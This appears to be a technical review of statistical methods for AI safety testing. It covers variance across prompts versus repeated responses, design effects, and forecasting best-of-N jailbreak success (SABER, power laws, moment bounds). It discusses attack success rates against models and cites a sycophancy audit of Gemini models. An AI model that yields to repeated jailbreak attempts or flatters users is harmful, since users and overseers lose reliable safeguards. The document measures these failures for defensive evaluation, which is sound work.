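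In their results, the unbiased estimator based on counting subsets was more accurate than the mixture on every data set and metric whenever the number of trials was at least k, so they recommend the mixture only for larger k and for intervals. Their evidence for the intervals is encouraging but weaker than it looks. On a 30-question competition with five trials per question, all 60 intervals contained the value calculated from 80 trials. But the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on average because they allow for a different choice of questions, while that value came from the same 30 questions.

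No check can determine how failure rates are distributed near zero. A prompt with a 0.5% failure rate gives ten safe responses 95% of the time, so with ten responses per prompt, the results look almost the same whether A's 80 clean prompts never fail or fail once in 200 tries. Two models of the prompts can therefore fit the data equally well but give different estimates of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

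### Checking someone else's fit

A reader with the counts can check A's 8% by hand. Checking a hierarchical model means rerunning software and, for *HiBayES*, also checking whether four separate simulations gave the same answer. Every choice of prior, shape and software setting gives a developer another chance to pick the version that looks best. Hariri and colleagues warn that their method could be misused by choosing priors selectively, and they ask for full documentation.

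Publishing the number of prompts at each count answers most of this objection, because anyone can then refit the model with a different prior or shape. Tironi and colleagues' fits took at most 1.4 seconds on one processor core. If the number of responses varies between prompts, the developer needs to publish n as well as c for each prompt. The developer should also report the direct estimates beside the fitted ones, since a reader who sees 8.0% next to 9.3% will know to ask about the shape.

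## Whether more responses can replace more prompts

An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 responses can send 100 prompts ten times each, as Model A's evaluators did, or 1,000 prompts once each. Both designs produce 1,000 labels and an unbiased estimate of the mean rate. The precision of that estimate depends on whether evaluators treat the prompts as the whole target of the test or as a sample from a wider population, and researchers disagree about which view to take.

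### The list itself or the prompts behind it

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample. An evaluator who cares only about one specific set of questions needs to measure only the noise from rerunning them. Wang thinks few cases are like this, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, and another equally good set of questions would have given a different score.

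In safety testing, the list itself matters more often than these examples suggest, for instance when a developer reruns known jailbreaks after an update. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, estimate only the average over a planned set of runs on a fixed list of tasks, with the model version, settings and random seeds also fixed in advance. This average is an even narrower target than the model's true rate on the list, because it leaves out runs that nobody planned.

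Economists have had a similar argument about when to account for groups in their data. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that the answer depends on how researchers sampled their units and assigned treatments, not on whether the adjustment would change the standard error. The usual adjustment is right if they observed a few groups out of a large population of groups, but it tends to overstate the standard error if they observed most of the groups they care about.

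By that rule, evaluators need to know how their prompts were chosen, and often nobody knows. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), which concerns comparisons among AI agents, warns that results describe only the named agents unless researchers had a sampling frame (a list of the population to draw from) or good reason to treat the agents as interchangeable. Few safety prompt sets have a sampling frame, so an interval for untested prompts usually depends on the assumption that they are interchangeable with the tested ones.

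### Where the variance comes from

Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the between-prompt variance, meaning the variance of the per-prompt rates p across the population. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the within-prompt variance, the average of p(1 − p). A prompt's observed share of unsafe responses averages n independent outcomes, so it varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. Since p also differs from prompt to prompt, the share for a randomly picked prompt has a total variance of $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/n$. Averaging over M independently picked prompts divides this by M:

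$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean rate})=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Mn}.$$

Miller derives this formula, as do Milletarì and Kundu. For a fixed list of prompts, $\sigma_b^2/M$ drops out because every repetition uses the same prompts. For a population of prompts, both terms count. Extra responses per prompt shrink only $\sigma_w^2/(Mn)$, while extra prompts shrink both terms.

Evaluators can estimate the two variances from the table of labels. For a prompt with c unsafe responses out of n, c(n − c)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). This estimate is 0.1 for A's ten prompts with one unsafe response, 0.278 for the six with five, and zero for the other 84. Their average is $\sigma_w^2$ = 0.0267. The observed shares of unsafe responses have a variance of 4.96/99, or 0.0501. Sampling only ten responses per prompt contributes $\sigma_w^2/10$ to that variance, and subtracting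 it leaves $\sigma_b^2$ = 0.0474.

| How the evaluator treats A's data | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed list of 100 prompts | 0.52 | 7.0% to 9.0% |
| All 1,000 responses pooled as independent | 0.86 | 6.3% to 9.7% |
| Sample from a population of prompts | 2.24 | 3.6% to 12.4% |

The pooled figure is too large for the fixed list, where differences between prompts don't matter, and far too small for the population. It would be correct if A's evaluators had used 1,000 different prompts with one response each.

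Some claims concern a finite collection of prompts larger than the list tested. Suppose the evaluators drew A's 100 prompts at random from a collection of 200 and want the rate for the whole collection. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) includes the classical correction for this case, which multiplies the between-prompt term by one minus the fraction sampled. Here the fraction is one half, and the standard error is 1.62 points. It would approach 2.24 points for a very large collection and would be 0.52 if the collection contained only the 100 prompts tested.

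### How many independent responses the data are worth

The intraclass correlation r is the share of the variance in single outcomes that comes from differences between prompts:

$$r=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

For A, r is 0.0474/0.0741, or about 0.64. For yes-or-no labels, r also measures how much one unsafe response raises the chance that another response to the same prompt is unsafe. For A, that chance rises from 8% to 67%, which is 64% of the way from 8% to 100%.

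If all Mn responses were independent, the variance of the mean rate would be $(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)/(Mn)$. Dividing the actual variance by this gives the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)r, and dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Mn}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. It adds that the average number of responses per group is a reasonable substitute for n when groups differ in size.

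Model A's design effect is about 6.8, so its 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches M/r, which is 156 for A, so ten responses per prompt already come close to the limit. This limit can be very low when M is small. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by a judge model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

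The design effect depends on the model as well as the prompts. Model B answered the same 100 prompts ten times each, but more of its variance lies within prompts. Its r is about 0.18 and its design effect 2.65, so its 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 377 independent ones. A few prompts can also shift the estimate of r. If two of A's four worst prompts had produced only safe responses, r would have been 0.53 instead of 0.64. Evaluators should therefore estimate r from their own data instead of using a published value.

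*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audits Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Keough collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and treated them as independent in the main tests. The limitations section reports a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt and a design effect of 5.15, so the responses are worth about 1,716 independent ones. The published intervals are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. The difference between model generations remained clear when Keough retested it with the prompt as the unit of analysis.

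Each of Keough's groups contains the answers of eight model variants to one prompt, under three sets of instructions, rather than repeated responses from one model. Differences between variants and instructions count as variation within the prompt, which lowers the correlation. Twenty-five responses from a single variant under one set of instructions would probably be more alike and provide less information.

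*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, has a similar structure, with four models answering each of 120 prompts five times. It warns that applying the design effect adjusts the uncertainty in the wrong direction when comparing models on shared prompts.

| Data | Prompts | Responses | r | Effective sample size | Ceiling M/r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
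| Model A | 100 | 1,000 | 0.64 | 147 | 156 |
| Model B | 100 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 377 | 545 |
| Keough | 350 | 8,830 | 0.171 | 1,716 | 2,047 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 120 | 2,400 | 0.258 | 407 | 465 |

Milletarì and Kundu use a simulation to show what happens when an analyst ignores which task each attempt belongs to. They gave each of 20 tasks a success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 attempts per task. The mean success rate was 48%. Its standard error was 7.3 points when they grouped attempts by task and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400. Only noise within tasks matters if the task list is fixed, and that noise alone gave a standard error of 2.0 points.

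As the number of attempts per task increased to 100, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, but the correct one levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks. Rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 imply r = 1/3, so no number of attempts on 20 tasks can give a smaller standard error than 60 independent attempts.

### Spending a fixed budget

If further prompts would vary as much as A's first 100, the variance formula predicts the precision of other designs:

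| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error for the population (points) | Standard error for the list tested (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.72 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.18 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Even unlimited responses to the original 100 prompts would reduce the population standard error only from 2.24 to 2.18 points. Spreading the same 1,000 responses over 1,000 prompts would reduce it to 0.86. The standard error for the fixed list of prompts depends only on the total number of responses, so collecting more responses can make it as small as the evaluator wants.

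Compared with one response per prompt, sampling more responses can reduce the variance by at most a fraction 1 − r, which is 36% for A. The limit is two thirds in Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. There, two responses per prompt cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. Safety data often resemble A more than Miller's example, since models refuse most prompts nearly every time.

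*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also concludes, for a different statistic with the same variance structure, that the best design for a fixed total number of responses is one response per prompt on as many prompts as possible. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Žatuchin, whose model predicted that going from one to 20 repeats would raise a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

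*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares ways to allocate the same number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using new questions first and then, when those ran out, new wordings of the instructions.

These results assume that a new prompt costs nothing beyond the response to it. In safety testing, someone may have to write the request, check that answering it would break the policy, and ask an expert what a dangerous answer would contain. If preparing a prompt costs g times as much as collecting and judging one response, the variance for a given total cost is lowest near

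$$n=\sqrt{g\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

For model A, this gives two or three responses per prompt when g is 10, and seven or eight when g is 100. Ten responses would be best if a prompt cost about 180 times as much as a response. For model B, whose responses to the same prompt vary more, about seven responses are worthwhile when g is 10. Repeating prompts can therefore make sense even for an evaluator who wants only the population mean, if good prompts are expensive.

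### What only repeated responses can show

A serious drawback of the design with 1,000 prompts and one response each is that it can't show how failure rates vary across prompts. If 80 responses were unsafe, the evaluators couldn't tell whether 80 prompts always fail and the rest never do, or every prompt fails 8% of the time. Pass@10 would be 8% in the first case and 57% in the second. Estimating per-prompt rates, or pass@k for any k above 1, requires repeated responses or an outside assumption about how prompts differ.

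A fixed list of tasks also needs some repeated runs. Cheng and colleagues point out that one run per task can give exactly the right average without giving any way to confirm it. The average is exact if all planned runs of each task agree, but the data would look the same if each task's other runs often disagreed with the one observed, so a valid interval has to allow for such disagreement.

Their solution is to run a random subset of the prompts twice. In their main example, they run each of 880 coding tasks once, then repeat 220 of them, chosen at random before any results are in. The interval can be narrower when fewer of the repeated tasks give different results on the two runs. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this method gave narrower intervals on average than picking 1,100 runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was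 30.6%.

Safety evaluators could use a similar design. Suppose A's evaluators had sent 800 prompts once and a random 200 of those a second time. The population standard error would have been 0.94 points, slightly above the 0.86 for 1,000 separate prompts. Half the share of pairs that disagree estimates $\sigma_w^2$, so A's value of $\sigma_w^2$ implies that about 11 of the 200 pairs would have disagreed. That is enough for rough estimates of r and pass@2, but not of pass@10.

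### The majority label as a standard

*The Instability of Safety* makes a different argument for repetition, based on how often a single response gives the wrong impression of a prompt. It sampled 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to each of 876 harmful prompts, with five responses at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label that most of the 20 responses received served as the correct answer for the prompt.

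One randomly chosen response matched that label on 92.5% of prompts, the majority label of three responses on 95.1%, and the majority label of ten on 97.8%. With the temperature fixed, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

The majority label is a poor standard for safety, however. A model that refused in 11 of 20 attempts and complied fully in the other nine would count as refusing, although almost half of its answers were unsafe. The responses being tested also count toward the majority label, so agreement has to reach 100% at 20 responses, however erratic the model is. Pooling four temperatures also produces a mix of responses that few users would encounter, since a product normally runs at one temperature.

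Matching the majority label isn't desirable when estimating the mean rate. If A's observed shares were its true rates, a single response would match the majority label on about 96% of prompts, counting evenly split prompts as half matched. Majority labels would move A's mean rate to between 4% and 10%, as rounding at temperature zero would, while single responses would average the correct 8%. The supposed misclassifications cancel out in the mean, but the majority rule counts every prompt that fails only occasionally as never failing.

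The experiment is more useful for deciding which categories need more responses per prompt. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses agreed. This was true of 89% of the 112 requests related to copyright and none of the 15 related to self-harm. An evaluator who wants per-prompt rates could collect more responses in categories that are known to be unstable. This doesn't bias the mean rate if the evaluator sets the number of responses for each prompt before seeing the results and gives every prompt equal weight.

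### When the prompts are related

All of these calculations assume that the M prompts are independent, and families of related prompts violate that assumption. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that more than 45% of the items in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, are near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Having a language model write prompts takes little effort but can also create such families. A model wrote most of Keough's 350 prompts from ten samples per category, so the correlation within prompts doesn't capture all the dependence in those data.

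Suppose A's 100 prompts are really 20 requests in five wordings each, and that the failures cluster by request:

| Requests | Unsafe share in the five wordings | Average for the request |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 100% in four, 50% in one | 90% |
| 1 | 50% in all five | 50% |
| 2 | 10% in all five | 10% |
| 16 | 0% in all five | 0% |

The counts for individual prompts and the mean rate of 8% are the same as before. But if the claim concerns new requests, the evaluators have only 20 independent units. Applying Miller's formula to the 20 averages gives a standard error of 5.0 points instead of 2.24, so the 1,000 responses give only about as much precision as 30 independent ones.

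The variance formula gains a third term in this case. With G requests, m wordings of each and n responses to each wording, the variance of the mean rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{Gm}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Gmn},$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance between requests and $\sigma_b^2$ now covers only differences between wordings of the same request. Neither more wordings nor more responses reduce $\sigma_g^2/G$. An evaluator who expands 20 requests into 1,000 prompts by paraphrasing them may therefore gain very little precision, although the data set looks fifty times as large.

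Even weak similarity matters when families are large. Kaur calculates that with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of ten prompts and 3.4 for families of 25. Miller found that grouping translations of the same question in MGSM, a set of mathematics questions in several languages, raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. With ten languages per question, that increase implies a correlation of about 0.28.

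The strongest published example is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896. The design effect was about 40, so several thousand questions were equivalent to 127 to 133 independent ones. For a model that answers 75% of questions correctly, accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark could no longer separate the leading models.

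### Which groups to count, and how few are too few

Some groups don't need this correction. If a policy lists twelve kinds of harm and the test covers all twelve, the evaluator didn't sample the categories, and a repeat of the test would use the same ones. The evaluator can then estimate the error within each category and combine the results using fixed weights. The same would apply to five jailbreak templates if the claim concerned only those five. For a claim about jailbreaks in general, the evaluator would have to treat the templates as a small sample.

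When an evaluator puts each of 20 requests into each of five templates, grouping prompts by request captures only part of the dependence, because a model may fail on one template whatever the request. The standard error has to account for both shared requests and shared templates, for example through a mixed model with random effects for request and template. Five templates provide little information about how much templates vary, however carefully the evaluator specifies the mixed model.

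Standard errors based on groups are unreliable when there are few groups. They tend to be too small, which makes the intervals too narrow. Didenko and colleagues, summarising earlier work in statistics, give about 50 groups as the usual minimum. They warn that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time may give them 8% to 12% of the time.

The 20 requests in the example fall within this range. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from −1.8% to 17.8%. Using Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of groups, raises the multiplier to 2.09, but the lower end is still below zero, which is impossible. On the log-odds scale, the 2.09 multiplier gives an interval from about 2% to 27%. This interval is wide mostly because two requests had high failure rates, and another set of 20 might have contained none or four such requests.

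With two or three groups, no method gives a useful interval for the population without strong assumptions. An evaluator who has tested three templates can report the rate for each one, with an interval for new requests in that template, and make no numerical claim about untested templates.

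## Whether a small sample can predict the result of many more attempts

An attacker with a script can send one prompt thousands of times. Evaluators pay for each response and for judging it, so they often stop at ten or a hundred. The estimator that counts subsets of responses works only up to k = n, so an evaluator with ten responses per prompt who wants pass@1000 has to extrapolate. Researchers disagree about whether this is reasonable. Several forecasts have come within a few points of the true value, but there is also a proof that the responses used for such a forecast are generally compatible with quite different answers.

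Prompts with small but nonzero failure rates cause the difficulty:

| Per-prompt rate | Chance that ten responses are all safe | Chance of an unsafe response in 1,000 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 35% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 10% |

A prompt that fails 1% or 0.1% of the time will usually show no failures in a ten-response test, but will probably fail for a persistent attacker. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when this problem arises: the failure rate is between about 1/k and 1/n, where n is the number of responses tested and k is the number of attempts to be predicted. Lower rates hardly matter within k attempts, and higher ones show up in the test.

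Model A's pass@1000 is about 20% if none of its 80 clean prompts can ever fail, but about 51% if each of them fails once in 2,000 attempts on average. In the second case, the evaluators would still have had a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures on those 80 prompts.

### Where the power law comes from

If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. The average over many prompts shrinks more slowly, because attacks succeed early on the prompts with high p and the remaining prompts have low p. Hughes and colleagues found that the average success rate of repeated jailbreak attempts roughly followed a power law, $-\log(\text{pass@}N)=aN^{-b}$, where pass@N is the share of prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Once that share is high, the left side is close to the share of prompts on which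 every attempt has failed. They fitted the curve to 1,000 attempts and extended it to 7,200, with errors of 6.3% for attacks using images and 2.5% for attacks using audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models whose final success rates were higher.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b at large k if and only if the density of per-prompt success rates near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. Their theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in Hughes and colleagues' data. Success against it rose faster than any power law because every request had worked at least once within the sampling budget, leaving no tail of very resistant requests.

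A new set of prompts may not have the kind of tail that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because striking patterns attract more research. They also point out that rates below one over the number of samples are too small to measure. Evaluators can count the prompts in that range, but they have to assume a curve to estimate how the rates are spread within it.

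### SABER

Feng and colleagues derive the power law from the beta-binomial model. Their method is called SABER, for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". If per-prompt rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, then for large N

$$\text{pass@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The speed of the increase depends only on α, which describes the distribution near zero. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of prompts still holding out by $10^{-\alpha}$, so about 40% of them remain if α is 0.4 and 10% if α is 1. (One passage in the paper says that a small α means fast growth, but its formulas imply the reverse.)

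The version that usually did best in their tests starts the curve at the measured pass@n:

$$\text{pass@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{pass@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This "anchored" estimator doesn't need β, and it starts from an observed value even when the Beta distribution fits imperfectly. For model A, pass@10 is 20% and the fitted α is about 0.055, so the forecast is 29% for 100 attempts and 38% for 1,000.

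Feng and colleagues calculate a confidence interval by putting the two ends of the interval for α into the same formula. Model A's α has a standard error of about 0.017, which gives a range of 24% to 35% for pass@100. This range is too narrow because the calculation treats the 20% at ten attempts as exact. Tironi and colleagues derive standard errors that allow for uncertainty in both fitted parameters, which give a range of roughly 18% to 41%. Either interval is valid only if the rates follow a Beta distribution, which fits Model A's table badly.

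### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They used all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true pass@1000. They then tried to predict that value from 100 of those attempts, drawn at random.

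The anchored estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, while putting each request's observed rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ was off by 12.04 points. The second method gives every request with no success in 100 attempts a rate of zero, so its forecast leaves out all the requests that would have succeeded later. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, and its discussion of a chart gives 1.8 against 9.4, but the twelve errors in the main results table average 1.66.

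Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low. The worst was 82.5%, where the true value was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety forecast than overestimating.

The test was also easier than many that evaluators face. The true pass@1000 was at least 72% in all twelve combinations and above 97% in six, which left little room for a forecast to be too high. The paper left out the most strongly defended models because of their cost. A model with a pass@100 of 3% might reach 5% or 50% by 1,000 attempts, and the experiment included no such case.

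The Beta distribution passed a check of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests that almost never or almost always failed. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested the method on another attack with 100 attempts per request, found the same two-peaked pattern, and concluded that the assumed shape was the part of the method that failed.

A plain Beta distribution also has no prompts with a failure rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that every prompt will eventually fail. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fraction π of prompts never fails and the curve levels off at 1 − π. Estimating π is difficult because no test of practical size can distinguish a prompt that can't fail from one that fails once in a million attempts.

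*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law itself, reporting that attack success doesn't follow a clean one. It also finds that the eventual exponential curve seen in earlier work is consistent with the limited size of the data sets. Any finite list of prompts has a lowest nonzero success rate. Once attacks have succeeded on the prompts with rates well above it, the curve has to become exponential, even if the list was drawn from a population that follows a perfect power law.

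### Better fits and better sampling

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also recommend the beta-binomial model and explain why fitting a straight line to the pass@k curve on logarithmic axes works poorly. For a single prompt with some safe and some unsafe responses, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others, so fifty points on the curve provide much less evidence than fifty independent measurements would. The slope at small k can also differ from the slope at larger k. In their tests, straight-line forecasts often exceeded 100%.

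Their second proposal is to sample each new response from the prompt with the fewest failures so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. Whether a prompt fails a quarter or three quarters of the time makes no difference to pass@1000, since it will fail within 1,000 attempts either way. For an idealised case in which each prompt's failure rate p is known, they show that the best number of responses for a prompt is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or one failure in 2,000 attempts when k is 1,000. On model A, the rule would sample no more responses from the four prompts that always fail and would concentrate on the 80 clean ones.

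They tested the combination on mathematics problems, programming problems and the harmful requests in AdvBench. They used 10,000 attempts per problem to establish the true values, but only 10,000 attempts in total, spread over 100 to 200 problems, for the forecasts in the main comparison. Their forecasts were the closest to the true values across models and data sets. The sampling rule helped in simulations, but they couldn't isolate how much it contributed on real data. They also concede that collecting more responses may not make the forecast converge to the true pass@k, because the fitted Beta distribution may not match the real spread of rates.

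Tironi and colleagues' mixtures of Beta distributions help with extrapolation, although they are less accurate than counting subsets when there are at least k trials. With ten trials per question and a target of k = 60, the mixtures reduced the average error in pass^60 from 12.0 to 4.9 points, compared with plugging in observed rates. They also reduced the error in the average of pass@1 to pass@60 from 5.1 to 2.9 points, but this second advantage had disappeared by about 40 trials per question. All of this evidence comes from reasoning questions and from k no larger than 80.

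### What n responses leave open

Singh and Singh object that a forecast beyond n depends on information that the responses don't contain. The first moment of the distribution of per-prompt rates is the average of p, the second is the average of p², and so on. They prove that n responses per prompt reveal only the first n moments of this distribution. Pass@k can be calculated from those moments for k up to n. For larger k, it also depends on higher moments, which can differ between distributions that share the first n.

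Two models can have the same expected results with two responses per prompt but very different results with 100. Suppose that on one model, 10% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. On another, about 2.4% of prompts always fail and the rest fail once in 38 attempts on average. With two responses per prompt, both models are expected to give two unsafe responses on 2.5% of prompts, one on 5% and none on 92.5%, so testing more prompts would not distinguish them. But pass@100 is 10% for the first model and 93% for the second.

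With more responses per prompt, the two distributions have to resemble each other more closely, but for every n and every larger k, some pairs still can't be told apart. Some results are exceptions. For example, if every prompt in an unlimited sample gave either all safe or all unsafe responses, each prompt's rate would have to be exactly 0 or 1, and pass@k would be the same at every k.

This affects how to divide a fixed number of responses among prompts. In a simulation with 10,000 responses, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts. That allocation is a good choice if the rates follow a Beta distribution. Without that assumption, adding more prompts at ten responses each makes estimates of the first ten moments more precise but gives no information about the eleventh.

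The theorem applies to prompts treated as random draws from a population. On a fixed list, each prompt's rate can be estimated from its own responses, so Singh and Singh don't claim that these rates are unknowable in principle. The problem remains in practice because ten responses give only a rough estimate of each rate.

### How wide the range is on real data

To measure the ambiguity, Singh and Singh used a public collection of 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama 3 models. They treated the observed rates as the truth and calculated what an evaluator would see with 16 answers to each of an unlimited number of similar problems. They then found the lowest and highest pass@1000 compatible with that evidence. They report the results as shares of unsolved problems, which are converted here to pass@1000:

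| Problems and model | Pass@1000 | Range compatible with 16 answers per problem | Ratio between the unsolved shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 183 |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 2,612 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 2.2 |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 1.5 |

Their main finding, that the ranges span factors from 1.5 to over 2,600, refers to the last column. In percentage points, the order is almost reversed. The factor of 2,612 corresponds to a range of less than eight points, and the factor of 1.5 to a range of 27. For safety testing, CodeContests is probably the most relevant case, because 87 of its 140 programming problems were never solved in 10,000 attempts. A well-defended model would have a similar group of prompts on which every attempt fails, and for such a model the range is wide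 in the units that most readers care about.

With 64 answers per problem, all four ranges narrowed almost to a single value. For the smaller model on MATH, the range was 93.2% to 93.4%. This is encouraging for evaluators who can collect more responses, but the calculation still assumes an unlimited number of problems. The width also depends on details that nobody would know in advance. In an artificial example, Singh and Singh changed only the rates of the easy problems, and the relative width of the range with 16 answers changed by a factor of 28.

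They also compared beta-binomial forecasts with the truth, this time using slightly smoothed rates so that no problem had a rate of exactly zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the forecast from 64 answers understated the share of unsolved problems by a factor of at least 85. The model solved one problem only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time, and no Beta distribution has that shape. The forecast pass@1000 was 99.999% and the true value was about 99.8%, so in a safety test this error would overstate the risk only slightly. On the other three sets, the forecasts of pass@1000 were one to four percentage points too low.

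The two sides therefore disagree less about the size of the errors than their main claims suggest. Feng and colleagues' table includes a forecast of 99.71% where the true value was 99.97%. The error is only 0.26 percentage points, but it makes the share of prompts on which the attack fails almost ten times too large. Percentage points are the better measure for someone who wants to know how many prompts an attacker can get through, while the ratio matters to someone counting the few that remain.

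### What model A's ten responses allow

Singh and Singh also give a bound that assumes only that the prompts are a random sample and that attempts on each one are independent at a fixed rate. It starts from the Clopper–Pearson interval, from a to b, for the share of prompts with no unsafe response in n attempts. For any k of at least n,

$$a^{k/n}\;\le\;1-\text{pass@}k\;\le\;b .$$

Eighty of A's 100 prompts were clean after ten attempts, so a is 70.8% and b is 87.3%. For k = 100, the exponent is 10 and $0.708^{10}$ is about 3%. Pass@100 therefore lies between about 13% and 97%. The low end would be right if no more prompts failed after the tenth attempt, and the high end if every prompt had the same failure rate. For 1,000 attempts, the range is about 13% to practically 100%.

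The high end can't be literally true of A, because four of its prompts failed every time and most never did. The bound ignores this, as it uses only the number of clean prompts. Singh and Singh describe a tighter version based on the full set of counts but did not carry it out for a finite sample. Even so, it is easy to find distributions that resemble A's table and lead to very different forecasts. In the second and third rows here, six prompts fail half the time and four always fail, as A's data suggest, and the other 90 vary:

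| Assumed rates | Expected clean prompts | Expected prompts with one unsafe response | Pass@100 | Pass@1000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The fitted Beta distribution | 80 | 5 | 29% | 38% |
| 60 prompts never fail, 30 fail 5% of the time | 78 | 9 | 40% | 40% |
| All 90 prompts fail once in 90 attempts | 80 | 9 | 71% | 100% |

The evaluators observed 80 clean prompts and 10 with one unsafe response. The third distribution comes closest to these counts, and it gives the developer the worst forecast. More prompts could help decide between these three, since the second predicts more prompts with exactly two unsafe responses than the third does. But the theorem implies that other disagreements would remain.

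A's evaluators could learn more by sampling a few prompts many more times. Suppose they choose 20 of the 80 clean prompts at random and send each one another 90 times, which takes 1,800 responses. On average, about two of the 20 would fail if the Beta distribution were right, five under the second distribution and thirteen under the third. Multiplying the share that fails by 80% and adding the 20% already observed gives an unbiased estimate of pass@100, without assuming a shape for the distribution. With only 20 prompts the estimate would be rough, but it would easily distinguish 29% from 71%.

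### Many different queries instead of many attempts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict something that sounds similar but is different, the highest per-prompt rate among a large number of queries. For example, they might use a test of 900 queries to predict the highest rate among 90,000. A deployed model receives an enormous number of different queries, and a developer may want to know how dangerous the worst will be.

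The method uses only the ten highest rates in the test. It converts each rate p to the score $-\log(-\log p)$, fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extends the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions.

In one experiment, a language model wrote queries meant to elicit information about 19 dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. Their method underestimated the worst rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

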